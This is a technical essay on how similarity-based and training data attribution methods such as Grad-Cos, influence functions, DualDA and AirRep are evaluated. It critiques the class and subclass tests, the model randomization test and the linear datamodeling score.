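Grad-Dot, the influence function and the Fisher kernel also use the label, but they often fail the class test. Hanawa and colleagues attribute this to the dot product. All three metrics can be written as a dot product of two vectors, one for the input and one for the training example, so a training example whose vector has a very large magnitude can get the highest score even if it points in a different direction from the input's vector.

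Suppose a good example and a bad one compete to explain the same input. The good example's score is at most its length times the input's length, which it reaches if it points in exactly the same direction. The bad example's score is its own length times the input's length times its cosine with the input. The bad example therefore wins whenever

length of good < length of bad × cosine of bad with the input.

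If the bad example's list is 100 times as long, a cosine just above 0.01 is enough.

Differences of that size arise easily. Suppose the model gives a typical training photograph a 99% probability of its own label and a 1% probability of one other class. The nonzero entries of its residual are then −0.01 and 0.01. For a mislabelled photograph, the model might give the label 1% and some other class 99%, so the entries are −0.99 and 0.99. If the two images have similar lengths as vectors, a logistic regression's gradient is about 99 times as long for the mislabelled one.

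In the smaller CIFAR-10 network, these three metrics selected only training images with extremely long lists, which were rare. The same few images came up for many different inputs, regardless of class. For an AGNews headline about John Kerry's lead in a California poll, which the model classified as world news, the influence function returned a sports headline about the death of a Greek judoka. It returned the same headline for a story about IBM hiring workers. Grad-Cos returned a headline about another Kerry poll for the first story and one about IBM's third quarter for the second.

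Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) had already measured this repetition in *RelatIF*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. With the influence function, only 4,869 different images filled those 50,000 places, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. With a form of relative influence, the number of different images rose to 26,430 and the average probability to 0.928.

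The influence function may still have been right about the model. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training example for each of 100 test images, one at a time, and retrained a logistic regression. Removing the examples ranked highest by the influence function changed the model about ten times as much as removing those ranked highest by relative influence. A mislabelled image can have a large effect on a model, and someone debugging the model would want to see it, but the class test still counts it as a failure if its label doesn't match.

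### What normalization repairs

The obvious fix is to divide each dot product by the lengths of its two vectors, which gives a cosine. Barshan and colleagues also arrived at a cosine by asking which training example would change the loss on the input most for a fixed amount of change to the model as a whole.

The repair usually works. Replacing Grad-Dot with Grad-Cos raises the average subclass score from 0.40 to 0.75, and replacing the influence function with relative influence raises it from 0.31 to 0.66. Replacing the Fisher kernel with a cosine version brings the largest improvement, raising the average subclass score from 0.18 to 0.71 and the class score from 0.23 to 0.96.

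CIFAR-10 is an exception for relative influence. The method's class scores there were 0.12 with the small network and 0.13 with logistic regression, barely better than picking any training image at random, and its subclass scores of 0.15 and 0.09 were below the floor. A method can therefore have the label in its formula and still fail to match it. One possible reason is that the inverse Hessian magnifies directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and these may outweigh the part of the gradient that carries the label.

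A repair can also raise a method's class score without helping it find much more than the label. Hanawa and colleagues replaced Grad-Dot's dot product with a distance, which doesn't favour long gradients either. On MobileNetV2 this raised the class score from 0.26 to 0.97, but the subclass score only from 0.20 to 0.28. The cosine did about as well on the class test (0.99) and much better on the subclass test (0.54), so the class test alone would show little difference between the two repairs.

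Normalization also removes information that helps find mislabelled training data. Researchers often find such data by scoring each training example against itself and looking for unusually high values. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for data attribution, points out that Grad-Cos can't do this, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1. The other metrics are useful for this task because of the same lengths that made them return bad explanations.

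Dividing by gradient length also doesn't remove every kind of repetition. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in music-generating models' attribution scores came from training clips scoring high or low for all outputs. In the smallest model, that share was 10.6% for both Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos. In another, it was 40.3% for Grad-Dot and 40.1% for Grad-Cos, against about 0.2% expected by chance. For both metrics, a clip's average score had almost no correlation with the length of its gradient. The outputs' gradients partly shared a direction, and clips whose gradients pointed the same way scored well for every output.

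This is consistent with the 2021 result, because Han and colleagues analysed all the scores, while a similarity-based explanation depends only on the top-ranked example, where a few extremely long gradients can matter far more. But it means a cosine can still rank the same examples highly for many inputs.

Researchers can check whether gradient length explains a result. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), which tries to trace a model's behaviour to individual training episodes, includes a control that ranks the episodes by gradient length alone, with no target behaviour. If the control does about as well as a real method, the method's apparent success may reflect only the size of the gradients. The control checks for this failure as the label-only method checks for label matching, and it takes just as little compute.

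### How the scores are used

The 2021 results have influenced which methods people choose. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses Grad-Cos mainly because it did best on the three tests, which the paper says ensures that its top examples are "also meaningful from a human perspective". The class scores can't support that claim, because a random image of the same class would score as well. The subclass scores give it some support, but on CIFAR-10 Grad-Cos found the wrong subclass for about half of the inputs or more, depending on the model.

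One of their own experiments shows how easily label matching can be mistaken for insight into a model. They trained a model to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The model learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. For one of these misclassified sheep, Grad-Cos, computed with the correct label, ranked training images of sheep with red squares highest. If every sheep in the training set had the square, as the set-up implies, any training image of a sheep chosen at random would have had one too.

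The second half of Bacha and George's method provides better evidence. It marks the pixels of the training image that most affect the Grad-Cos score. The marks concentrated on the red square rather than the sheep, and the square became more important as they added it to a larger share of the images. Choosing a random sheep image wouldn't produce such a map, and the label "sheep" doesn't reveal where the square is.

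## Can a method pass the subclass test without explaining the model, or fail it unfairly?

A method can pass the subclass test without explaining the model. The cosine similarity between raw inputs, which doesn't use the model, averages 0.67 on the test over the 13 models that Hanawa and colleagues trained. Compared on the same models, it beats or ties eight of the eleven model-based metrics listed earlier. A metric can also describe a model accurately and still fail, because the model may not separate the subclasses or the training example that mattered most may belong to a different subclass.

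### Passing without the model

A method that only compares raw inputs is a model-free baseline. The model affects its subclass score only because the test leaves out inputs the model misclassifies. Otherwise, the success rate is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the original class of the closest training example.

How well raw-input distance works depends on the dataset. It scores 0.93 on MNIST with the small network and 0.95 on Segment. Two handwritten sevens have ink in many of the same places, so no model is needed to match them. On CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, it scores only 0.26, not far above the label-only floor of 0.20. Two photographs of cats may have few pixels in common, and the closest match to a cat on grass may be a frog on grass.

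The same thing can happen with text. For the AGNews headline about John Kerry's poll lead, the raw-input cosine returned the same headline as Grad-Cos. Shared words such as "Kerry" and "poll" were enough for the raw-input cosine to find it.

A dataset like MNIST or Segment is therefore a poor choice for showing that a metric captures something about the model. Grad-Cos scores 0.97 with the MNIST network, but the cosine between raw inputs scores 0.95 without using the model at all. With the Segment network, Grad-Cos scores 0.81, which is worse than comparing the raw inputs. These datasets can still expose a bad metric, since a metric that scores 0.2 on MNIST does much worse than comparing pixels. CIFAR-10 leaves far more room for a model-based metric to improve on the raw-input baseline.

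Requiring a metric to beat the model-free baseline and the label-only method separately isn't strict enough, because a method can combine them by showing the closest raw input among the training examples with the predicted label. The combination never does worse than the model-free baseline on this test. If the closest example overall has the right subclass, it also has the right merged label, so the combination still selects it. If the closest example has the wrong label, the combination selects a different example, which may have the right subclass.

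### What Grad-Cos compares when there are two classes

Hanawa and colleagues have in effect already run this combined baseline, because Grad-Cos reduces to it for two-class logistic regression. They publish the general formula but not this consequence, so the reading of their scores below is inferred from their algebra.

For logistic regression, Grad-Cos is the cosine of two residuals times the cosine of two inputs. With two classes, the residual cosine is exactly +1 if two examples have the same label and −1 if they don't, however confident the model is, which leaves

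Grad-Cos = cos(x, x′) if the labels match, and −cos(x, x′) if they differ.

Pixel values and word counts are never negative, so the cosine between two such inputs is never negative either. Examples with the predicted label therefore rank first, in order of their similarity to the input. With measurements that can be negative, an example with the other label could rank first if it pointed in nearly the opposite direction to the input. If the model adds a constant to each weighted sum, the formula still holds with a 1 appended to every input.

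Grad-Cos explanations depend on the trained weights only through the predicted label. If one model classified a vehicle as "A" because of its length and another because of its height, Grad-Cos would give the same explanation for both.

The table compares the subclass scores. The column for logistic regression shows what the predicted label and the input cosine achieve together.

| Dataset | Label-only floor | Input cosine | Grad-Cos, logistic regression | Grad-Cos, neural network |
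|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.43 (small), 0.54 (MobileNetV2) |
| TREC | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| AGNews | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Vehicle | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Segment | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

*The input cosine scores are from the logistic regression runs.*

On AGNews, the label alone should score 0.50 and the input cosine scores 0.53, but the two together score 0.72. A metric that scores 0.65 could therefore beat each one alone without using any information beyond the label and input similarity.

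CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where Grad-Cos scores higher on a neural network (0.54 on MobileNetV2) than on the logistic regression (0.39). On the other five, a method that used only the predicted label and the input cosine might match or beat Grad-Cos on the network. This comparison is rough because each model gets different inputs right. Raw-input distance scores 0.93 with the MNIST network and 0.96 with the less accurate logistic regression, probably because the weaker model's mistakes remove some of the harder digits. A proper comparison would run the label-and-cosine method on each network's own test inputs. Until someone does that, the CIFAR-10 result is the best evidence that Grad-Cos finds subclasses by using what a network computes.

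The confidence also cancels for a two-class network, but Grad-Cos compares the gradients of the difference between the two class scores instead of the raw inputs. These gradients depend on all of the network's parameters, so Grad-Cos reduces to input similarity only for linear models.

Relative influence scores higher than Grad-Cos on two of the logistic regressions (0.80 on AGNews and 0.91 on Vehicle), but it isn't clear that this reflects the model either. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, show that the Hessian of a two-class logistic regression is a weighted covariance matrix of the training inputs. Relative influence therefore compares inputs after rescaling them by how much the training data vary in each direction. The model determines the weights, which are largest for examples with predicted probabilities near 0.5, but rescaling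 without these weights needs no model and might account for most of the gain.

Merging the classes into three or more groups would avoid part of the problem. Residuals can then point in different directions even when the labels match, so the model's probabilities affect the ranking. But it would also raise the label-only floor, from 0.2 to 0.3 for ten classes merged into three.

### The model randomization test

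Researchers often use the model randomization test to catch methods that ignore the model. It comes from work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes the test as comparing the map for a trained model with the map for a model whose parameters have random values. Many saliency methods fail because the two maps are similar. Such a method can't help anyone debug the model, because it would produce much the same map whatever the model had learned.

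Hanawa and colleagues compared rankings of the training examples instead of maps. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They looked for average correlations between −0.088 and 0.088, the range they would expect 95% of the time if the true correlation were zero.

The raw-input metrics had a correlation of 1.00 on every model, so they failed the test. Grad-Cos passed on all 13 models, with average correlations from −0.07 to 0.04. Several hidden-layer metrics also failed. The worst was the dot product over all layers, which had a correlation of 0.97 on the Vehicle network.

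Whether the test would catch Grad-Cos on a two-class logistic regression depends on a detail of how researchers run it. They have to decide which label the random model's explanation is for:

- **Same label for both models.** The two rankings are identical, because they depend only on the label and the raw inputs. The correlation is 1, and the test catches the method.
- **Each model explains its own prediction.** If the models agree on an input, the correlation is 1. If they disagree, every score changes sign, which reverses the ranking and gives a correlation of −1. If they agree on half of the inputs, the average is 0, and the method passes.

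We should expect the trained and random models to agree on about half of the inputs. Even if the random model always outputs "A", the trained model will agree with it half the time when the groups are balanced. An average between −0.088 and 0.088 requires agreement on roughly 46% to 54% of inputs.

The problem extends to two-class neural networks, where changing the explained label also reverses a Grad-Cos ranking. Any correlation between the trained and random models therefore counts as positive on some inputs and negative on others. The average can be close to zero even if the rankings are nearly the same apart from their direction. Holding the label fixed avoids this, as would reporting the spread of correlations across inputs.

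The published test doesn't cover the two-class case. The accuracies Hanawa and colleagues report alongside it are for the models with the original classes. The MNIST logistic regression, for example, had an accuracy of 92% with the original classes and 88% after merging. So Grad-Cos passed the randomization test on one set of models and the subclass test on another.

The results also suggest that each model explained its own prediction. If both models had explained the same label and ranked nearly all the examples with that label at the top, their rankings would have a correlation of about 0.27 with ten equal classes and 0.56 with four, even if the rankings were otherwise unrelated. For the logistic regressions on MNIST and Vehicle, Grad-Cos had correlations of −0.03 and −0.06. The calculation assumes that input cosines are positive, which may not hold for Vehicle, so confirming this would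 require checking the code.

Passing this test can show that a ranking changed along with the model, but not that the change improved the explanation. The influence function and the Fisher kernel passed on every model, yet their average scores on the subclass test were below the label-only floor. A method that assigned new random scores each time would also pass.

A failure can be misleading too. The all-layer cosine failed on MNIST, where raw pixels already match most digits correctly. If a trained network also treats similar-looking digits as similar, an accurate explanation of it will resemble the explanation of an untrained network. In *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) warn against using randomization tests as the main criterion for selecting or discarding methods. They found that these tests rank saliency methods differently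 than measures of faithfulness do.

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that attribution scores computed on models with no training on the target dataset were still informative on a range of tasks. Stand-in models from a different architecture family did badly, even with access to the target model's outputs, so the architecture alone may supply some of the useful similarity. A good score on the subclass test therefore doesn't show that a method used what the model learned. For Grad-Cos on MobileNetV2, one could run the test on an untrained copy of the network, with the explained labels held fixed, and see how much of the 0.54 remains.

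### Models that discard the subclasses

Suppose a model learns to classify digits as "odd" or "even" and treats all odd digits the same way. The model then doesn't connect a test image of a "7" more closely to training images of "7" than to images of "3". A faithful method has no basis for preferring another "7", so it should score no higher than the label-only floor.

Hanawa and colleagues accept that explanations will fail the test if a model ignores subclasses in both training and prediction. But that is true only of explanations that depend on the model. A two-class logistic regression reduces each image to one number, which measures how strongly the image points towards "A" or "B", so it has no separate category for each digit. Grad-Cos still scores 0.98 on the MNIST logistic regression, because it gets the information about digits from the pixels. Six of the 13 models are two-class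 logistic regressions.

To check whether the neural networks capture the subclasses, Hanawa and colleagues used UMAP to plot the activations from all hidden layers in two dimensions and looked for subclass clusters. The clusters were relatively clear for MNIST and TREC, but vague and without explicit boundaries for CIFAR-10 and AGNews. They conclude that the models capture the subclasses, although perhaps not perfectly.

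The plots are weak evidence for that conclusion. They don't measure how well the subclasses separate, and a two-dimensional picture can distort distances. The activations also include early layers, which may keep much of the input's structure with or without training. The clusters are clearest on the two datasets where raw inputs do well (raw-input distance scores 0.93 and 0.78 with the MNIST and TREC networks) and vague on the two where they do badly (0.26 to 0.40). Clusters in the raw data could produce the same pattern. Plots of untrained networks would have shown whether training contributed to the clusters.

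Later researchers have mostly taken the condition for granted. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses the subclass test, says that the network "is assumed to learn" how to tell the subclasses apart.

Research on neural collapse gives some reason to doubt this. In neural collapse, the last-layer activations of training examples with the same label converge towards a single point if training continues after the model has stopped making errors on the training set. If the collapse were complete, a network trained on the labels "A" and "B" would have the same last-layer activations for cats and trucks if both were labelled "A".

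In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) ran an experiment close to the subclass test. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 image network on the five labels. The activations collapsed into five clusters by the standard measures. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that corresponded to the original classes, and these were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

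To measure how much information remained, they split each merged class into two clusters without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the ten resulting clusters from the activations. With the best matching of clusters to original classes, this classifier was right on more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test set, about the same as a network trained on the ten original labels.

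This is much better evidence than the plots, but it doesn't settle the question for other networks. Yang and colleagues found the finer structure in two families of image networks, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. The strength of this structure also varied with the training settings. They merged classes in pairs, whereas the subclass test usually puts about five CIFAR-10 classes in each group.

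Yang and colleagues also found that the choice of groups matters. The CIFAR-100 dataset sorts its 100 classes into 20 natural groups. A network trained on these groups mixed up bicycles with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, though it kept bicycles apart from buses and trains. When they merged the 100 classes at random instead, the network separated the classes much better. This supports using random groups in the subclass test, since they make false failures less likely. But a good score with random groups may not carry over to a real product, where a label usually covers things that resemble each other.

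For MobileNetV2, the last-layer distance and cosine score only 0.29 and 0.32, which suggests that its last layer doesn't separate the subclasses nearly as well as ResNet-18's does. These two metrics could therefore describe that layer accurately and still fail the test. The all-layer cosine scores 0.71, against 0.29 for the raw-input cosine, so the subclasses are easier to find somewhere in the earlier layers than in the pixels. A researcher could check each layer directly by training a small classifier to predict the subclass from its activations. If that classifier fails at every layer, a low score on the subclass test is weak evidence against the explanation method.

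### Influential examples from another class

The most influential training examples often have the predicted label, as the class test requires. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), the most helpful training images for a photograph labelled "samosa" were other samosas with the same triangular shape and golden-brown colour. The paper also reports harmful examples that expose confusion between classes, but a test that uses only the top-ranked example leaves those out.

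Even the most helpful training examples can come from a different class than the image being explained. Koh and Liang explained a network's prediction that an image showed a fish and not a dog, and found dogs among the most helpful training images. A dog image can move the boundary between the classes so that the model becomes more confident about a particular fish, and removing that image would then increase the loss on the fish. An influence method that ranks the dog image first measures this effect correctly but fails the class test.

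A method can also fail the test because it describes the model accurately. In a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found many training images of 7s that made the model less confident about one test image of a 7. The model treated them as very different from the test image. Leaving the Hessian out of the calculation made every 7 count as helpful and every 1 as harmful, for the same reason that two-class Grad-Cos always prefers matching labels. This simplification makes the class test easier to pass by discarding true information about the model.

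To check their influence estimates, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on all ten digits and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. They removed these images one at a time and retrained, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. But when Hanawa and colleagues applied the influence function to a logistic regression for the same ten digits, it passed the class test only 26% of the time. The training sets differed in size, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a method can predict the effect of removing data quite well and still do badly on the class test.

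This doesn't make the influence function a good choice for explaining predictions to users, and a caption about decision boundaries may not help someone who is shown a dog as the explanation for "fish". Hanawa and colleagues limit their criteria to users who expect supporting evidence for a prediction. They also warn against dismissing new ideas for relevance metrics just for failing the tests. A failure is a reason not to show the example to these users without further explanation, but it is poor evidence that the metric is wrong about the model.

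### Can a frog explain why a cat is an animal?

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a cat "animal", and the explanation is a training image of a frog. The explanation passes the class test but fails the subclass test. Some users would see nothing wrong with it, since frogs are animals too, and cats and frogs both have eyes.

Hanawa and colleagues discuss this example and defend the stricter requirement. They agree that some users would accept the frog by working out a taxonomy in which cats and frogs belong together. But the designer of an explanation can't count on all users to think of the same taxonomy, and a user will find the explanation implausible if it conflicts with theirs. Another cat avoids the problem because it fits any taxonomy that includes cats.

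The argument works as advice on what to show people when nothing else is known about them, but it is less convincing as a reason to count every frog as a failure. Few explanations of any kind would be plausible to every possible user. An experiment could measure how many users would reject the frog by showing people frogs, dogs and trucks as explanations for cats and recording their reactions.

The random groups make it harder to apply the argument to published scores. In the actual test, the label is "A", not "animal", and "A" might contain cats, frogs and trucks. A metric that explains a cat with a frog gets the same score as one that explains it with a truck, although users would surely find the truck worse. Dogs end up in the same group of five as cats in four out of nine cases, and choosing a dog that closely resembles the cat then also counts as a complete failure. Publishing which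 wrong subclasses a metric selects would let readers tell near misses from absurd ones, and would take almost no extra work.

The reply also concerns only plausibility. If a model recognises animals by their eyes, a frog with prominent eyes may be a more faithful explanation than a cat whose eyes are closed. If a model doesn't distinguish bicycles from motorcycles, like the one trained on the natural CIFAR-100 groups, a motorcycle can accurately explain why it classified a bicycle as a vehicle. Requiring another bicycle might reassure the user, but it would also wrongly suggest that the model distinguishes the two.

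## Do newer attribution methods and language models face the same problem?

Newer attribution methods and language models face the same problem. One newer method gets a perfect class score because of the signs in its formula. In a version of the class test for language models, a text-comparison tool that doesn't use the model scores higher than methods built to explain it. Retraining tests, which train models on altered data to check whether attribution scores predicted the change, are harder to pass without explaining the model. But they take a lot of compute, their results are noisy, and they measure the training process more than any one trained model.

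The newer methods belong to training data attribution, the broader family that includes similarity-based explanations. Researchers also use attribution scores for other purposes, such as choosing training data.

### A perfect class score from the signs in a formula

*DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2025) compares nine methods on three image networks, using the class test, the subclass test and five other measures. The largest network, a ResNet-50, was trained on AwA2, which contains animal photographs in 50 classes. The paper's own method, DualDA, replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Many examples get a weight of zero in that sum, which keeps the explanations short.

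On AwA2, DualDA has a perfect class score, and only three of the eight other methods score above 0.2: Representer Points, which also replaces the last layer; TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from several stages of training; and Arnoldi, a fast approximation of the influence function.

The perfect score follows from the formula. To explain why the model gave input x the label c, DualDA scores training example i as

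λ_ic ⟨f_i, f_x⟩,

where f is the list of activations that feed into the last layer. The weight λ_ic is zero or positive if example i has the label c, and zero or negative otherwise. In networks like these, the activations normally come from a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the dot product can't be negative either. Only examples labelled c can then get a positive score. They take the top places whatever they look like, as long as enough of them have nonzero weights. This fits the finding that DualDA does best on the class test at every setting Yolcu and colleagues tried.

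For the subclass test, they merged dissimilar classes in pairs and measured what share of the top five examples had the right subclass. Because the score is an average over the five, a method that only matches the merged labels is still expected to score K/C, which is 0.5 if every class has a partner. DualDA scored between 0.45 and 0.70 on AwA2, with the lower scores at settings that use fewer training examples.

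A score of 0.45 is about what a random training image with the predicted label should get, even though the dataset has 50 classes. Yolcu and colleagues average over all test images, including misclassified ones, which would lower this floor to half the model's accuracy, or 0.45 for a model that is right 90% of the time. Unequal class sizes would raise it. DualDA's best setting scores well above the floor on any of these assumptions, and so do all its settings on MNIST, where scores range from 0.72 to 0.96.

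Grad-Cos is among the methods that scored below 0.2 on the AwA2 class test, although it scored 0.99 on MobileNetV2 in 2021. One possible reason is that Yolcu and colleagues compressed each gradient to 128 numbers by random projection to save time. This adds an error of about 0.09 to a typical cosine. Among tens of thousands of training images, a few unrelated ones would reach a cosine of about 0.35 by chance, enough to outrank real matches with modest cosines. If that is the cause, Grad-Cos with full gradients might still match nearly every label.

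Another of their measures, shortcut detection, is harder to pass by matching class labels alone. They add a frame and a small box to some training images of one class, so the model learns to associate the marks with that class. Then they add the marks to images of other classes and keep those the model now misclassifies. For these images, a good method should rank the marked training images above the unmarked ones in the same class. DualDA does this perfectly on AwA2, Representer Points scores 0.2, and the rest fail almost completely.

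A label-only method's score would roughly equal the share of the class that carries the marks, so a score of 0.2 may or may not be better than that baseline. The marks are also visible in the pixels, so a method that compares raw images might find them without using the model.

### Tasks, sources and safety labels

Language models produce text, so there is usually no predicted class to match. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, adapt the class test by using labels that come with the data. Their version, called data classification, checks whether the training examples ranked highest for a test example share its label. They use three datasets:

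- **FLAN** contains 66 language tasks, and the label is the task.
- **Tulu** combines 12 source datasets, and the label is the source.
- **SafeRLHF** contains responses that annotators marked as safe or unsafe, and the label is that mark.

The model never has to output any of these labels, so the test is closer to the subclass test than to the original class test. A method can't copy the label from the prediction, but it may still be able to recognise the label from the wording of the prompt or the response.

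Sun and colleagues compare three methods. LoGra is a version of relative influence that compresses each gradient, here to either 1,152 or 18,432 numbers. GTE-Small is a general text embedder with 30 million parameters, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. It has no access to the language model being explained. AirRep, their own method, further trains GTE-Small to predict how different sets of training data affect a language model.

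| Method | FLAN (task) | Tulu (source) | SafeRLHF (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, 1,152 numbers | 71.6% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| LoGra, 18,432 numbers | 85.4% | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| GTE-Small | 50.6% | 76.6% | 90.6% |
| AirRep | 86.4% | 88.2% | 87.2% |

GTE-Small scores highest on SafeRLHF and ties with the smaller LoGra on Tulu. It would give the same rankings for any language model, including an untrained one, so its 90.6% shows only that similar texts tend to have the same safety label. LoGra might still have found the examples that made the model's response more likely, but its lower score on this test can't establish that it did.

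Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep trails GTE-Small on SafeRLHF because its training conversations contained no harmful content. That may explain why AirRep is worse at recognising unsafe text, but it doesn't show whether unsafe training examples caused an unsafe response.

On FLAN, GTE-Small is far behind, so a high score looks more like evidence that LoGra uses the language model. But AirRep gets 86.4% with an encoder that, like GTE-Small, sees only the text when it ranks examples. It learned in training which features of the text matter, and it didn't need gradients from the model being explained to identify the task.

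The random baseline also varies across datasets. If the labels are equally common, a random training example matches 1.5% of the time on FLAN, 8% on Tulu and 50% on SafeRLHF. A score of 78% on SafeRLHF is therefore much less impressive than 72% on FLAN.

### Class outliers and repeated examples

Neither label test penalises a method for repeatedly returning the same example. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a classifier of dog and fish photographs and a spam filter for text messages. A class outlier is a training example with a high loss, often because it looks partly like another class. On the photographs, these outliers appeared in the explanations of many unrelated inputs.

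They propose a property called distinguishability, meaning that a method gives specific explanations for different inputs. They measure it in three ways:

- **Popularity** is the probability that a given training example appears in an explanation.
- **Active domain** is the number of different training examples the method ever uses.
- **Explanation overlap** takes two explanations and divides the number of examples they share by the number of different examples in both, then averages over pairs of inputs.

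They also measure relevance and correctness. Relevance is the average similarity between an input and its examples. Correctness relies on planted rules, one of which made every French text message spam. For a French message, correctness is the share of the explanation's examples that are also French, whether they follow the rule or break it.

The table shows three of the four methods, with ten examples per explanation. Datamodels trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear model that predicts each model's output based on which examples were in its subset.

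| Method | Relevance | Explanation overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Datamodels | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Relative influence | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

An overlap of 0.16 means that two explanations share nearly three of their ten examples. Relative influence reduces the number of shared examples to about one and raises relevance, but its correctness falls from 0.82 to 0.30. Nematov and colleagues explain that examples that follow or break a planted rule have high losses, and relative influence penalises them for this. They argue that a class outlier can be a good explanation for a similarly ambiguous input, so a method shouldn't always suppress outliers.

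The published active-domain figures are harder to use. For every method shown, they fall as explanations get longer. They couldn't fall if they were shares of the training set, as the definition suggests, because a top-ten list contains everything in the top two. They may instead be shares of all the positions in the explanations, in which case they can be compared only between lists of the same length.

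Distinguishability detects a method that always shows the same cat, but it gives a near-perfect score to one that shows random cats. With 1,000 images per class, two random sets of ten images from the same class would share only 0.1 images on average. Relevance would detect the random cats, but it compares photographs using the embeddings of a pre-trained network, so a method that picks the nearest neighbours in those embeddings would get the highest possible score without using the classifier. Correctness has a similar weakness, because a text search could find other French messages.

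Later methods try to avoid outliers without dividing by gradient length. *AIDE* (2024) proposes example-based explanations designed to be robust to outliers. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about an input without them. Examples therefore get credit for resolving uncertainty rather than for having noisy labels.

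### What the toolkits measure

A method's ranking can depend on which software its developers use to evaluate it. Yolcu and colleagues ran their comparison with quanda, a toolkit by Bareeva and colleagues that includes the class test, and reported both label tests alongside retraining tests. Their main comparison averages each method's rank over all seven measures, so a class score that follows from a formula can improve the overall result.

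*dattri* includes neither label test. It measures leave-one-out correlation, the linear datamodeling score (both explained below) and how well methods detect mislabelled training data. It also leaves out data selection, a common attribution test that trains a model on the highest-scoring examples, because earlier research found problems with it.

Newer libraries are designed for language models. *dattri-LLM* (2026) evaluates fidelity by retraining models on altered data. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source versions of several leading methods that can handle very large models and datasets. It also includes a retraining test for a small language model.

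### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, measures how well attribution scores predict what a model would do if it had trained on different data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe it as a standard way to evaluate attribution methods. It works like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, often half its size.
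2. Train several models on each subset, with different random seeds. Record each model's output on the test input, such as how strongly it favours the correct class, and average over the seeds.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. This sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
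5. Repeat for many test inputs and average the correlations.

Suppose a method predicts that the first of four subsets will produce the highest output, followed by the second, third and fourth. The actual order is second, first, third and fourth. The rank correlation is 0.8. A perfect prediction would give 1, and random predictions would average 0.

The method has to get more than the top example right, because every example in a subset contributes to the prediction. A method that just picks a random cat would do badly. But a label-only method could score above zero by assigning 1 to every cat and 0 to everything else, which makes its prediction the number of cats in the subset. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains 2,500 cats on average, with a standard deviation of about 34. If models trained on a few more cats are slightly more likely to predict "cat", this method will get some of the ranking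 right.

Researchers would have to measure that floor. It has no simple formula because it depends on how strongly the model responds to the number of examples in each class. Using subsets with equal numbers from every class would remove the advantage.

### Do the leaders on label tests also lead after retraining?

Newer attribution methods and language models sometimes face the same problem. Sun and colleagues report LDS for the same methods on the same three datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 100 random subsets of each dataset. The scores are correlations multiplied by 100. TF-IDF, which compares texts by the words they share and gives more weight to rare words, is an extra baseline that doesn't use the language model.

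| Method | FLAN | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, 1,152 numbers | 13.3 | 10.2 | 24.8 |
| LoGra, 18,432 numbers | 19.8 | 14.9 | 26.8 |
| GTE-Small | 0.9 | 1.1 | 26.8 |
| TF-IDF | 2.5 | 5.2 | 24.9 |
| AirRep | 21.1 | 15.1 | 46.1 |

On FLAN, the four methods from the earlier table rank in the same order on data classification and LDS. On Tulu, GTE-Small and the smaller LoGra tie at 76.6% on data classification, but their LDS scores are 1.1 and 10.2, respectively. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small has the best data classification score, but AirRep has by far the best LDS.

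AirRep began as GTE-Small and was then trained on the outcomes of retraining, so comparing the two shows what that training changed. On SafeRLHF, AirRep predicts the effects of training data better than GTE-Small (an LDS of 46.1, up from 26.8) but matches labels slightly less accurately (87.2%, down from 90.6%).

Some of the LDS gain came from a better way of combining the scores of many examples, which doesn't affect the label test. In a separate experiment averaged over four datasets, retraining the encoder added about 12 points, and the new combining method added about 6. A similar weighting improved plain GTE-Small only marginally.

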